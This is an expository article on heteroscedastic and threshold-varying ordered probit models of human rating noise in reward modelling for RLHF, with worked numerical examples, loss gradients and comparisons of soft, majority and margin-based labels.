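# Heteroscedastic ordinal models of human rating noise in reward modelling

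## Graded ratings, reward models and the ordered probit

A reward model learns from human judgements to score responses to prompts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), AI developers use these scores to train language models to give answers that people prefer. Many of the judgements are graded ratings, in which a rater places one answer on a scale from 1 to 5, or says that one of two answers is much better, slightly better or no better than the other. Raters often disagree, and they disagree more about some answers than about others.

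The ordered probit is a statistical model of such grades. It treats each grade as a coarse record of a latent judgement, an unobserved continuous opinion that varies around a mean with normally distributed noise. The standard deviation of that noise is the same for every input in the basic, homoscedastic form, but can vary with the prompt and the response in the heteroscedastic form. A separate extension, the generalized ordered probit, lets the cuts between grades vary instead. A reward model that allows for disagreement might not learn false confidence from answers that divide people.

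### How ratings become rewards

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model further with a reinforcement learning algorithm. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model is usually a language model too, with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and response into a single number.

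The same number can also select outputs without further training. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) test their reward models with both best-of-N and PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm). Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also responds to their size, so an exaggerated difference between two responses can distort training even when the better one scores higher.

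Graded ratings for reward models come in two forms, and *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies a public dataset of each. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters each give every response its own helpfulness grade from 1 to 5. In MultiPref, four raters compare two responses and judge either that one is slightly or significantly better or that the two are tied.

Grades of single responses are easy to convert into graded comparisons. Zhang and colleagues subtract one grade from the other and count a difference of 1 as a slight preference and a difference of 2 or more as a significant one. The difference doesn't show whether the answers are good or bad overall, so a pair graded 5 and 4 is treated the same as a pair graded 2 and 1. But it is also unaffected by a lenient rater who adds a point to every grade, as long as the raised grades still fit on the scale.

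### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models use only the direction of a preference. The standard model of binary preference, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, gives each item a positive strength and sets the chance that the first beats the second at its share of their combined strength. If each strength is the exponential of a reward r, the formula for two responses y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x becomes

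P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

Δ is the reward gap. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to each rater's choice. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the gaps.

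Fang and colleagues write the noise model behind this formula as a latent judgement of each response, equal to its reward plus random noise from a standard Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve). The difference between two such noises follows a logistic distribution, which yields the formula. The noise has the same spread for every input, so the model can represent disagreement only as a smaller gap between the two rewards. A gap near zero may therefore mean that all raters find the two responses about equal, or that half strongly favour one and half the other.

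The binary formula also ignores the grade. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to include it. The Llama 2 developers subtracted a margin from the gap, for instance 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better", so that stronger preferences required larger gaps. The HelpSteer2 developers multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference. Another team replaced the all-or-nothing label with a probability, such as 0.95 for the strongest grade and 0.65 for the weakest. Afsharrad and colleagues object that somebody has to pick these numbers by hand, and that none of the adjustments follows from an account of how people assign grades. The ordered probit provides such an account.

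### Building the ordered probit

Greene and Hensher (2009), in *Modeling Ordered Choices*, introduce the model with film ratings. A subscriber's liking for a film can fall anywhere on a continuous scale, but the rental website accepts only whole numbers from 1 to 5. A 5 may therefore mean mild enjoyment or intense pleasure. The model describes how the continuous liking becomes a whole-number rating.

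It begins with the latent judgement U, which has a mean that depends on the prompt and response and a normal noise term:

U = r(x, y) + σε, where ε is normal with mean 0 and variance 1.

The noise scale σ is the standard deviation of the latent judgement around its mean. In the homoscedastic model, σ is the same for all inputs.

Thresholds then cut the latent scale into grades. Five grades need four thresholds, τ₁ < τ₂ < τ₃ < τ₄. A rater whose latent judgement falls below τ₁ gives a 1, one between τ₁ and τ₂ gives a 2, and so on up to a 5 above τ₄. The intervals can differ in width, so the step from 3 to 4 can represent a larger change of opinion than the step from 4 to 5.

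The probabilities follow. Write Φ for the standard normal cumulative distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The probability of a grade no higher than k is the probability that U falls below τₖ:

P(grade ≤ k) = Φ((τₖ − r(x, y)) / σ).

Subtracting the same expression for the grade below leaves the probability of exactly k:

P(grade = k) = Φ((τₖ − r(x, y)) / σ) − Φ((τₖ₋₁ − r(x, y)) / σ),

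with τ₀ at minus infinity and τ₅ at plus infinity, so that the five probabilities sum to one. Fitting the model means choosing the mean function and the thresholds that make the observed grades most probable.

A worked case shows how the model behaves. Set σ at 1 and the thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and let the mean take three values:

| Mean latent judgement | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 | Standard deviation of grades |
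|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 24.2% | 38.3% | 24.2% | 6.7% | 1.01 |
| 0.8 | 1.1% | 8.6% | 28.5% | 37.6% | 24.2% | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 6.1% | 24.2% | 69.1% | 0.63 |

The noise scale is 1 in every row, but the grades vary much less for the best response because most of its latent judgements fall above the last threshold, where they all count as a 5. Unequal disagreement in the grades therefore does not prove that the noise in the judgements is unequal.

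Multiplying the mean, the thresholds and σ by the same positive number leaves every probability unchanged, so analysts usually set σ to 1 by convention. Adding a constant to the mean and all thresholds also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they also fix one threshold at zero or omit the intercept from the mean. Beyond these conventions, the model makes the more substantive assumption that all raters share the same thresholds. Greene and Hensher concede that this is unrealistic, because one person's 4 can easily be another's 3.

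In graded comparisons, the latent judgement is of the difference between two responses. Its mean is the reward gap, and if the two responses carry independent noise of scale σ, its noise scale is √2σ. The thresholds lie on both sides of zero, with ties in the middle. Zhang and colleagues place them at ±0.5 and ±1.5 in one of their models. With those thresholds, a reward gap of 1 and a noise scale of 1 for the difference, 31 per cent of raters call the first response significantly better, 38 per cent call it slightly better, 24 per cent call a tie and 7 per cent prefer the second.

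The ordered logit replaces the normal noise with logistic noise, which has somewhat thicker tails and, in its standard form, a variance of π²/3 instead of 1. Greene and Hensher find no compelling case for either distribution, and applications are split about evenly between them. Afsharrad and colleagues apply the logit to the reward gap, with thresholds learned from the training data. If the scale has two grades and the threshold is zero, their model reduces exactly to Bradley-Terry.

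Ordinal models can also train on single responses. *WildReward* (2026) sorts users' reactions in real conversations into four grades, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and fits an ordinal regression to them. Its reward is the expected grade, a probability-weighted average of the numbers 1 to 4. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gets the grade probabilities for each response from the language model's output layer, without adding a scoring layer.

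### Overfitting a contested output

A contested output is a response, or a pair of responses, on which raters' grades diverge substantially. A reward model overfits a contested output when it learns a large reward gap even though raters are split. For example, if 60 per cent of raters prefer the first of two responses, a Bradley-Terry reward gap of 0.41 reproduces that share, but a gap of 3 predicts that 95 per cent prefer it.

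Ordinary overfitting lowers accuracy on held-out data, and developers usually guard against it by training for only one pass through the dataset, as Lambert notes. An accuracy test can miss inflated gaps because it checks only which response has the higher score. If 60 per cent of raters prefer the higher-scored response, accuracy is 60 per cent whether the gap is 0.41 or 3. The average log loss penalises confident mistakes, so it rises from 0.67 for the smaller gap to 1.25 for the larger. Zhang and colleagues found that, in practice, standard reward models gave contested pairs gaps similar to those of pairs on which raters agreed, even after training on every individual rater's label.

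Small panels make the diagnosis harder. If 80 per cent of all potential raters prefer one response, a random panel of five will still split three to two in that response's favour about one time in five. A reward model that has learned from many similar pairs may then be correct to give a larger score gap than the panel's vote implies.

### Rater noise and the model's own uncertainty

Rater noise is variation among human judgements of the same output. A reward model's estimates can also be uncertain because its training data are a finite sample of possible texts and include too few of the relevant kind. *RewardUQ* (2026) expresses this second, "epistemic" uncertainty as upper and lower confidence bounds around the reward.

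More data can reduce a reward model's uncertainty, but not the disagreement among raters. Asking another hundred people about a divisive poem measures their disagreement more precisely but doesn't reduce it, whereas training on another hundred thousand comparisons should narrow the model's confidence bounds. A reward model may have plenty of relevant training data for a poem that divides readers and little for a sum in a rare language, even though every competent rater would agree on the sum. The σ in the ordered probit represents only rater noise.

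*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures model uncertainty in a reinforcement learning setting by the spread across an ensemble of value-predicting networks, and rater noise by the spread across several annotations of the same action. It then assumes that the error in the reward stays within a bound that depends on the two. This is a reasonable working assumption for model uncertainty but more doubtful for rater noise, since people can differ over a matter of taste while the average of their opinions is known precisely.

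Preference datasets make the separation hard in practice. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts RLHF with chess, where Bradley-Terry-type ratings are based on far more games than players. In RLHF, the number of responses is comparable to the number of comparisons. With so few judgements per response, a reward model has to estimate the noise on each response largely from judgements of similar responses.

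### Three readings of disagreement

Suppose five raters give a response the grades 2, 2, 4, 4 and 4. One interpretation is that the response deserves a 4 and two raters made mistakes. If so, the disagreement is error to average away, and the majority label (the answer most raters gave) is a sensible training target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions time pressure among the conditions that shape preference labels. Mistakes made in a hurry tend to cancel as more raters are added, but mistakes that raters share do not. The same textbook warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If most raters do this, adding more of them makes the majority label more likely to reflect that bias.

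Another reading is that the spread comes from the input. Judgements vary more for an ambiguous request than for a simple factual question, but one mean and one noise scale per input describe them adequately. The heteroscedastic ordered probit is designed for this situation.

The remaining possibility is that raters have distinct preferences, which a single mean and spread cannot describe. One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift; one response has 356 words and the other has 53. Raters who want detail and raters who want brevity can each judge carefully and consistently, and the average may describe neither group. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that pooling many evaluators' comparisons produces a score that depends on how the sampling, the label model and the loss function combine their views, not a neutral human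 preference. A larger σ would show that these raters disagree, but not which of them prefer detail and which prefer brevity.

The grades alone give limited evidence of whether raters are spread widely around one mean or split into separate camps. If the thresholds are equally spaced, a single normal distribution cannot produce peaks at 2 and 4 with a dip at 3, so a stable pattern of that shape would be evidence against a single mean and spread. Peaks at 1 and 5 are weaker evidence because a wide spread can also produce them. With the thresholds of the worked case, a mean of 0 and σ at 3, about 31 per cent of raters give a 1 and another 31 per cent give a 5, even without camps. Following the same raters across many responses gives better evidence, since people with a settled taste for brevity should consistently fall on the same side of the split.

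## Letting the noise or the thresholds depend on the input

The heteroscedastic ordered probit makes the noise scale σ a function of the input, so that a poem can have a larger one than a sum. Let x now stand for the whole input, prompt and response together, and write μ(x) for its mean latent judgement, which still serves as the reward. The model becomes

P(grade ≤ k) = Φ((τₖ − μ(x)) / σ(x)).

Subtracting the same expression for the grade below again gives the probability of exactly k. Training maximises the log-likelihood, which is the sum over all ratings of

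log [Φ((τₖ − μ(x)) / σ(x)) − Φ((τₖ₋₁ − μ(x)) / σ(x))],

where k is the grade that the rater gave. The thresholds have no x in them, so every input shares them.

### One network with two outputs

A reward model needs few extra parameters to let the noise depend on the input. The language model turns the prompt and response into a vector of features, and the usual scoring layer computes μ(x) as a weighted sum of them. A second weighted sum of the same features, s(x), gives the noise scale. With 4,096 features, this adds 4,096 weights and a constant to a network with billions of weights.

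The sum s(x) can be negative but σ(x) cannot, so a function has to convert s(x) into σ(x). Williams (2010), in *Fitting heterogeneous choice models with oglm*, uses the exponential, σ(x) = exp(s(x)), which is always positive. Adding 0.69 to s(x) doubles the noise scale. When s(x) = 0 the noise scale is 1, and if this holds for every input, the model reduces to the ordinary ordered probit. Zhang and colleagues instead take the absolute value of the network's output and add 0.1. This keeps σ(x) away from zero, where a tiny change in the mean would swing a predicted probability from almost 0 to almost 1.

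Zhang and colleagues also replace Φ with the logistic function because it made training more stable. As a result, σ is no longer the standard deviation of the latent judgement. The standard logistic distribution has a standard deviation of about 1.81, so a predicted σ of 0.5 implies a latent standard deviation of about 0.9. The substitution doesn't affect which inputs have more noise than others, but the σ values are not directly comparable with those of a true probit.

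### The noise in a comparison

When a rater compares responses A and B, the mean of the latent difference is still the reward gap, μ_A − μ_B, but its variance becomes

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

Here ρ is the correlation between the two latent judgements across raters. It is positive if raters who like A more than most people also tend to like B more than most people. Two nearly identical answers should have a ρ close to 1, because whatever a rater likes or dislikes in one is also in the other. If σ_A and σ_B are both 1, the noise scale of the difference is 1.41 when ρ is 0, but only 0.45 when ρ is 0.9. When ρ is high, raters can therefore disagree a lot about how good the two answers are and still agree on which is better.

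The correlation can also be negative. In the necklace example, raters who enjoy the 356-word answer may find the 53-word answer too thin. If ρ is −0.5, the noise scale of the difference rises to 1.73.

Zhang and colleagues estimate ρ as the share of raters who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1 chosen on development data. This captures the idea that similar responses get similar judgements. The estimate is never negative, so it cannot represent opposed tastes. A new pair has no labels, so they use ρ only in training. If the constant is 1 and every rater calls a tie, ρ is 1 and the noise scale of the difference falls to |σ_A − σ_B|.

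To see what the noise scale does to the grades, take thresholds at ±0.5 and ±1.5. The first two rows below have the same reward gap and different noise:

| Reward gap | Noise scale of the difference | A much better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 16% | 68% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | 40% | 20% | 17% | 12% | 11% |
| 0.75 | 1 | 23% | 37% | 30% | 9% | 1% |

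With little noise, two-thirds of raters call A slightly better and almost nobody prefers B. With more noise, 23 per cent prefer B, but the share who call A much better also rises, from 16 to 40 per cent. If the noise scale has to be 1, as in the last row, a smaller gap of 0.75 matches the 60 per cent of raters who prefer A in the noisy case, but it predicts too many ties and too few strong preferences on either side.

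The model assumes that a larger σ pushes ratings towards the ends of the scale, as when people hold strong and opposite views. This is debatable, because people who find a comparison difficult may choose a tie instead. If nobody could decide on a pair, most of its ratings would then be ties, and the model would fit them with a small gap and a small σ, as if raters were sure that the two answers were equal.

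### Strict and lenient raters

In their first statement of the film-rating model, Greene and Hensher give each viewer a personal set of thresholds. For a rater a, the model becomes

P(grade ≤ k) = Φ((τₖ,ₐ − μ(x)) / σ(x)).

In the earlier worked case, 24 per cent of raters give a 5 to a response with a mean of 0.8. A strict rater, whose thresholds are all 0.5 higher, has a 12 per cent chance of giving it a 5, and a lenient rater, whose thresholds are all 0.5 lower, has a 42 per cent chance. Raters can also differ in how far apart they place the thresholds. Someone who dislikes extreme grades puts the lowest and highest thresholds far out and rarely gives a 1 or a 5.

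Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-RUBRIC*, provide some evidence on how much this matters. They had 24 professional annotators grade conversations with an IT-help assistant from 1 to 4, and found that the distribution of grades varied widely between judges. Their evaluation system, LLM-Rubric, asks a language model nine questions about a conversation and passes the answers to a small network, which predicts each judge's grade. Some of the network's weights are shared by all judges and others are specific to one judge. On 223 real conversations, removing the judge-specific weights cut the correlation between predicted and actual satisfaction from 0.35 to 0.20.

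Personal weights can capture both a judge's tastes and thresholds, but another experiment partly separates the two. Hashemi and colleagues gave the network each judge's actual answers to the other eight questions. The correlation was 0.72 with personal weights and 0.58 without. They then kept the shared network and adjusted only its final score for each judge, using a curve that could shift or stretch the scores but not reverse their order. Personal thresholds would have much the same effect. The correlation rose to 0.65, and the typical error fell from 0.39 to 0.30 of a grade, against 0.29 for the fully personal network. Differences in scale use therefore seem to explain most of the shared network's extra error, but only about half of its lost correlation.

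A model with common thresholds will count differences in strictness as noise. If raters' strictness has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the noise scale is otherwise 1, the fitted noise scale will be √(1² + 0.5²), or 1.12. The increase is the same for every input as long as developers assign raters at random. If one batch goes to raters who vary more in strictness, its outputs will look more contested for reasons unrelated to their content.

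This problem affects comparisons less, because a lenient rater adds the same bonus to both responses and it cancels out. In the example, the shared bonus gives the two judgements a correlation of 0.2, so the term −2ρσ_Aσ_B removes exactly the variance that the bonus added.

Each rater must grade enough examples for their personal thresholds to be estimated. Zhang and colleagues report that about 1,000 raters worked on HelpSteer2, averaging 75 examples each, and 189 worked on MultiPref, averaging 225. A five-point scale has four thresholds per rater, so 75 examples are enough to work with but leave the rarely crossed thresholds uncertain. Pulling each rater's thresholds towards the group average would reduce that uncertainty.

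Survey researchers also use anchoring vignettes, which Greene and Hensher discuss in their review. For example, respondents who rate their own health also rate the health of fictional people in short descriptions. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so differences in those ratings point to differences in thresholds. This works only if people understand the descriptions in the same way and apply the same standards to them as to themselves. The equivalent in reward modelling would be a small set of responses that every rater grades. It would suit factual answers better than poems, since raters may disagree about how good a poem is even when their thresholds are the same.

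### Thresholds that move with the input

Thresholds can also depend on the text. Raters might reserve a 5 for code that runs without errors, yet give one to any pleasant poem. A general model of this kind fixes the noise scale at 1 and lets every threshold vary:

P(grade ≤ k) = Φ(tₖ(x) − m(x)).

The heteroscedastic probit is a restricted case of this model. Setting m(x) = μ(x)/σ(x) and tₖ(x) = τₖ/σ(x) turns one formula into the other, so doubling the noise scale has the same effect as halving the mean and all the thresholds. The noisy comparison in the table, with a gap of 1 and a noise scale of 2, has the same probabilities as one with a gap of 0.5, a noise scale of 1 and thresholds at ±0.25 and ±0.75. These probabilities could mean that raters disagree more about this pair, or that they disagree no more than usual but use strong words for small differences.

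The heteroscedastic model must shrink or stretch all thresholds by the same factor. If the step from 2 to 3 is twice as wide as the step from 3 to 4 on one input, it must be twice as wide on every input. With five grades, the general model can move four thresholds independently, while the heteroscedastic model can adjust only a mean and a noise scale. Only the general model can describe raters who choose a tie when undecided, because this widens the interval for ties and leaves the others the same.

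The restriction disappears with three grades, such as "A better", "tie" and "B better", because there are only two thresholds, and a suitable mean and noise scale can reproduce any positions they take. A developer with three-grade data therefore cannot tell varying noise from varying thresholds by comparing how well the two models fit.

Williams gives an example from a survey in which 2,293 Americans rated, on a four-grade scale, how far they agreed that working mothers can have relationships with their children as warm as those of mothers who do not work. Tests showed that the survey year and the respondent's sex did not fit the assumption of common thresholds. Letting both variables have different effects at each threshold raised the model's chi-squared statistic, a measure of fit, from 302 to 338 but added four parameters. Williams proposes an alternative heteroscedastic model that adds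 only two parameters, one for each variable's effect on the noise scale.

Varying the thresholds and varying the noise can have similar effects, as an older example shows. Greene and Hensher reproduce estimates from a 1985 paper by Joseph Terza, who let the upper of two thresholds depend on the same five variables as the mean. One variable had a coefficient of 125 in the mean and 167 in the threshold, so a higher value made both the lowest and the highest grades less likely. A model with constant noise and common thresholds cannot produce this pattern, because a higher mean always makes the highest grade more likely. Noise that shrinks as the variable rises can produce it by concentrating the grades in the middle. Greene and Hensher print the estimates without standard errors, so their precision is unclear.

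When thresholds depend on the input, their effects can be impossible to distinguish from changes in reward. If all the thresholds for long responses fall by 0.5, the grades change exactly as they would if the reward of long responses rose by 0.5. Greene and Hensher note more generally that Terza's model is indistinguishable from one in which the variables affect the latent judgement differently at each grade. This is a serious problem for a reward model because the developer wants to know whether long answers are better or whether raters grade them more generously. The heteroscedastic model avoids the ambiguity by using the same thresholds for every input, an assumption that may be false.

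Varying thresholds also need a safeguard against crossing. If a network computes each threshold separately, the threshold between 3 and 4 may fall below the one between 2 and 3, which makes the probability of a 3 negative. Varying only the noise avoids this problem, because dividing ordered thresholds by a positive σ(x) preserves their order.

### Statistical origins

These models are much older than reward modelling. Afsharrad and colleagues trace their approach to Peter McCullagh's 1980 work on ordinal regression, among other sources. Greene and Hensher describe two lines of research that developed almost separately. Biologists used ordinal models for experiments such as insecticide trials, in which an insect could end up dead, moribund or alive, while social scientists used them for surveys. Greene and Hensher think that assuming constant noise and common thresholds is probably safe for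 fruit flies but doubtful for heads of households who report on their own well-being. Raters of AI outputs are more like the heads of households, so the same doubt applies to them.

Social scientists call the heteroscedastic version a location-scale model or a heterogeneous choice model. Williams writes it as two equations, one for the latent judgement and one for the logarithm of σ. The two equations may share variables or use entirely different ones. He stresses that ignoring unequal noise does more harm here than in ordinary linear regression, where it makes the standard errors wrong but leaves the estimated effects unbiased. In ordinal and binary models it also biases the estimated effects, because the model can estimate them only relative to the noise.

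His main example is a 1999 study by Paul Allison of 301 male and 177 female biochemists. Each published article appeared to improve a man's chance of promotion about twice as much as a woman's, with coefficients of 0.074 and 0.034. But women's careers may have been less predictable. When Allison allowed the noise scale to differ between the sexes, he estimated it to be 35 per cent larger for women, and the remaining difference in the effect of articles was no longer statistically significant.

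The same thing can happen with rewards. Suppose that correcting an error raises the latent judgement by 1 for both factual and creative prompts, but the noise scale is 1 for factual prompts and 2 for creative ones. A binary model with constant noise would learn a gap of 1 for the factual prompts and 0.5 for the creative ones. Raters would appear to care less about errors in creative writing, when in fact they only disagree more.

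Williams also shows that the opposite interpretation can fit equally well. Robert Hauser and Megan Andrew studied how family background affects whether pupils move on to the next stage of education, and concluded that some of its effects weaken by a common factor from one stage to the next. A model with constant effects and growing noise fits their 88,768 records with exactly the same likelihood. Their outcomes were binary. Graded outcomes carry more information, but how much they help depends on whether the thresholds are shared.

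### Fixed thresholds, learned thresholds and hand-set margins

Developers also have to decide how to set the thresholds. Zhang and colleagues fix them at ±0.5 and ±1.5, which in effect rounds the latent difference to the nearest whole grade, so one unit of reward corresponds to one step on the scale. Fixed thresholds are simple and give μ and σ a definite unit, but they may not match how raters use the scale.

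Suppose the gap is 0, the noise scale is 1, and raters call a tie only when the difference lies within ±0.2. About 16 per cent of them will call a tie. A model with tie thresholds fixed at ±0.5 can match that share only with a noise scale of 2.5, but the share of strong preferences still implies a noise scale of 1. The fitted value will be a compromise between the two, so raters' reluctance to call ties will look like disagreement.

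Afsharrad and colleagues learn the thresholds together with the rewards. Their data have seven grades, from −3 to +3, and therefore six thresholds. The model learns the lowest threshold and the logarithms of the distances between neighbours, which keeps the thresholds in order because the exponential of any number is positive. A symmetric version places the thresholds at equal distances on either side of zero and needs only three numbers. This makes sense if swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the grade, and it usually performed better than the version with six free thresholds.

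Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a model places every training pair in the correct interval, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. Training would then push the rewards and thresholds towards infinity. A penalty on the squared size of the learned thresholds prevents this.

The hand-set adjustments to the Bradley-Terry loss have no thresholds, and they can behave oddly when raters disagree. Suppose 60 per cent of raters call A much better and 40 per cent call B much better. The plain Bradley-Terry gap is again 0.41. With the Llama 2 margin of 3, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.32, which under Bradley-Terry corresponds to 91 per cent support for A. The margin pushes the gap strongly in the direction each group prefers, and the larger group's push mostly prevails. So a margin meant to reflect strong preferences can exaggerate the gap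 on the pairs that divide raters most sharply.

The HelpSteer2 multipliers leave the gap at 0.41 in this case, because they give all strong preferences the same extra weight. But they can overturn a majority. If 60 per cent of raters slightly prefer A and 40 per cent strongly prefer B, multipliers of 1 and 3 give weights of 0.6 for A and 1.2 for B, and the gap becomes 0.69 in favour of B. That may be a reasonable way to balance many weak preferences against fewer strong ones. Soft labels with a target of 0.95 for strong preferences shrink the gap in the first case slightly, from 0.41 to 0.36.

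In practice, learned thresholds have an advantage over hand-set adjustments, but not in every case. Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models on two datasets and scored the results on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, which makes twelve comparisons. Their symmetric model had the best overall score in seven, and another model with learned thresholds had the best in one. Hand-set adjustments scored best in the other four, which were three of the four Mistral comparisons and one that used Zephyr and RewardBench.

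Fitting thresholds after training doesn't close the gap. Afsharrad and colleagues froze reward models they had trained with hand-set adjustments, fitted thresholds to their outputs and tested them on 448 held-out pairs. The best of these models missed the human grade by 1.73 steps on average, compared with 1.06 for the model that had learned rewards and thresholds together. Even that model predicted the exact grade only 30 per cent of the time.

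### Varying noise and learned thresholds together

Afsharrad and colleagues learn the thresholds but keep the noise constant, while Zhang and colleagues vary the noise but fix the thresholds. Hashemi and colleagues, in an appendix footnote to the LLM-Rubric paper, describe a model with both learned thresholds and varying noise. A network would predict the mean and spread of a normally distributed latent judgement for each text and judge, and learned thresholds specific to each judge would convert that judgement into a grade. They call this a nonlinear, heteroscedastic version of ordered probit regression.

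The ordinal version in the footnote is one of the extensions that Hashemi and colleagues propose but did not need for their experiments. The system they tested uses a softmax, which gives each grade a separate score and ignores the order of the grades. They say that the ordinal version needs fewer parameters, and that its latent values might be easier to compare across judges if the judges differ mainly in their thresholds. But the latent scale has no natural unit, so they suggest an additional training term that ties it to the printed numbers by rewarding the network when the normal curve is high at the grade the judge gave.

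Zhang and colleagues have tested part of this design. Their network predicts a noise scale for each response, and it identified contested pairs better than single-reward models did. But it uses the same fixed thresholds for every rater, so we cannot tell from their results whether some of the noise it learned was a difference in how people use the scale.

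## How the training loss treats contested ratings

When a rater gives a grade to which the model assigned a low probability, training can move the mean, which is the reward, towards that grade or raise the noise scale σ. The theoretical case for the heteroscedastic model depends on the second option. If a larger σ accounts for the disagreement over a contested output, individual ratings change the reward less.

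### Moving the mean or raising the noise

For a single rating of grade k, write

a = (τₖ₋₁ − μ)/σ, b = (τₖ − μ)/σ and P = Φ(b) − Φ(a).

Here a and b are the distances from the mean to the thresholds on either side of the grade, measured in noise scales, and P is the probability of the grade. The loss is −log P. Let φ be the standard normal density, which is the derivative of Φ. A small increase in μ lowers a and b by 1/σ times that increase, so the gradient of the loss is

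∂loss/∂μ = (φ(b) − φ(a)) / (σP).

A small increase in log σ shrinks a and b in proportion to their own size, which gives

∂loss/∂(log σ) = (bφ(b) − aφ(a)) / P.

Training moves each quantity against its gradient. The table shows the resulting pushes for the earlier worked case, with thresholds at ±0.5 and ±1.5, a mean of 0.8 and a noise scale of 1:

| Grade given | Probability | Push on μ | Push on log σ |
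|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | −2.64 | +6.08 |
| 2 | 8.6% | −1.66 | +1.83 |
| 3 | 28.5% | −0.74 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 37.6% | +0.18 | −0.89 |
| 5 | 24.2% | +1.29 | +0.90 |

Grades near the mean μ lower the noise scale σ, and distant grades raise it. For a grade of 1, the gradient for log σ is 2.3 times as large as the gradient for μ, a ratio equal to the distance from the mean to the lowest threshold. As this distance grows, more of the adjustment goes into the noise. It takes about seven grades of 4 to cancel the upward effect of a single 1 on log σ.

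With the mean at 0.8, doubling σ from 1 to 2 raises the probability of a grade of 1 from 1.1 to 12.5 per cent. If σ stayed at 1, the mean would have to fall to −0.35 to give the same probability. Doubling σ also weakens the downward pull of another grade of 1 on the mean, reducing the size of the loss gradient from 2.64 to 0.82.

For a continuous target y, Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, use the loss (y − μ)²/(2σ²) + ½ log σ², where μ is the predicted mean and σ² is the predicted noise variance. A large σ shrinks the first term, so an example with high predicted noise has less influence on the mean. They call this effect learned loss attenuation. The second term penalises high predicted noise, which stops the network from ignoring all the data. They report gains of 1 to 3 per cent on image tasks.

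The ordered probit loss has no separate penalty term for noise, and it penalizes high noise heavily only when raters use the middle of the scale. When σ is large, the probability of a middle grade falls in proportion to 1/σ, so the loss on that grade rises like log σ, as in Kendall and Gal's formula. But the probabilities of the lowest and highest grades each approach one half, so the loss on those grades levels off at about 0.69 instead of rising without limit.

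### What soft labels already achieve

Suppose three of four raters prefer response A to response B. If a developer keeps only the majority label, the Bradley-Terry loss is log(1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is the reward for A minus the reward for B. The gradient with respect to Δ is −1/(1 + e^Δ), which is negative for every Δ, so training on this pair raises Δ without bound.

With a soft label of 0.75, the gradient becomes 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)) − 0.75. It reaches zero at Δ = ln 3, about 1.10, and above that value training reduces the gap. Training on the four votes separately gives the same average gradient. Keeping every label therefore removes part of the overfitting without any model of noise, so σ is worth adding only if it improves on that result.

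In a large dataset, majority labels rarely make a reward gap grow without limit, because the reward model fits many similar pairs at once and some of their majorities favour the opposite response. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, analyse the case where raters vote independently and share one underlying scoring rule. A model trained on majority labels then learns roughly the probability that a panel's majority is right, which is higher than the probability that a single rater is. If 75 per cent of raters prefer A, the majority of a five-person panel prefers A 90 per cent of the time, and the gap settles at about 2.16 instead of 1.10. The inflation grows roughly with the square root of the number of raters, so a larger panel makes the reward model more overconfident.

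In Cheng, Asi and Duchi's analysis, whether soft labels work better than majority labels depends on whether the assumed probability curve is correct. The direction of the scoring rule determines the ranking. If the curve is correct, the variance of the estimated direction falls in proportion to 1/m with m raters when the developer keeps all labels, but only to 1/√m with majority labels. If the curve is wrong, for instance because some raters are more consistent than others, extra raters stop reducing the variance of the all-label estimate but still improve the majority-label estimate. Majority labels can therefore be safer for ranking responses, even though they exaggerate the gaps between them.

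Soft labels also protect only against disagreement that shows up in the panel. If 75 per cent of all raters prefer A, a random panel of four will unanimously choose A about 32 per cent of the time. The soft label is then 1, and it pushes the gap up just as a majority label would. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, study the extreme case of a pair with a single vote. In their example, three responses have true Bradley-Terry rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first response with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. The first response has a 73 per cent chance of winning this lone comparison, which sends the fitted gap to plus infinity. If it loses, the gap goes to minus infinity, and a policy trained on the rewards will choose the third response, whose true reward is 0. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues update the labels as well as the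 model after each pass through the data, moving hard labels towards the model's predictions. Frequently compared pairs still reach the right gap, while a lone vote has little effect.

A learned noise scale would not solve the problem of the lone vote. Once the mean is on the side of that vote, the loss falls as σ shrinks, so the model becomes even more confident. It can do better only if it has seen similar inputs on which raters disagreed.

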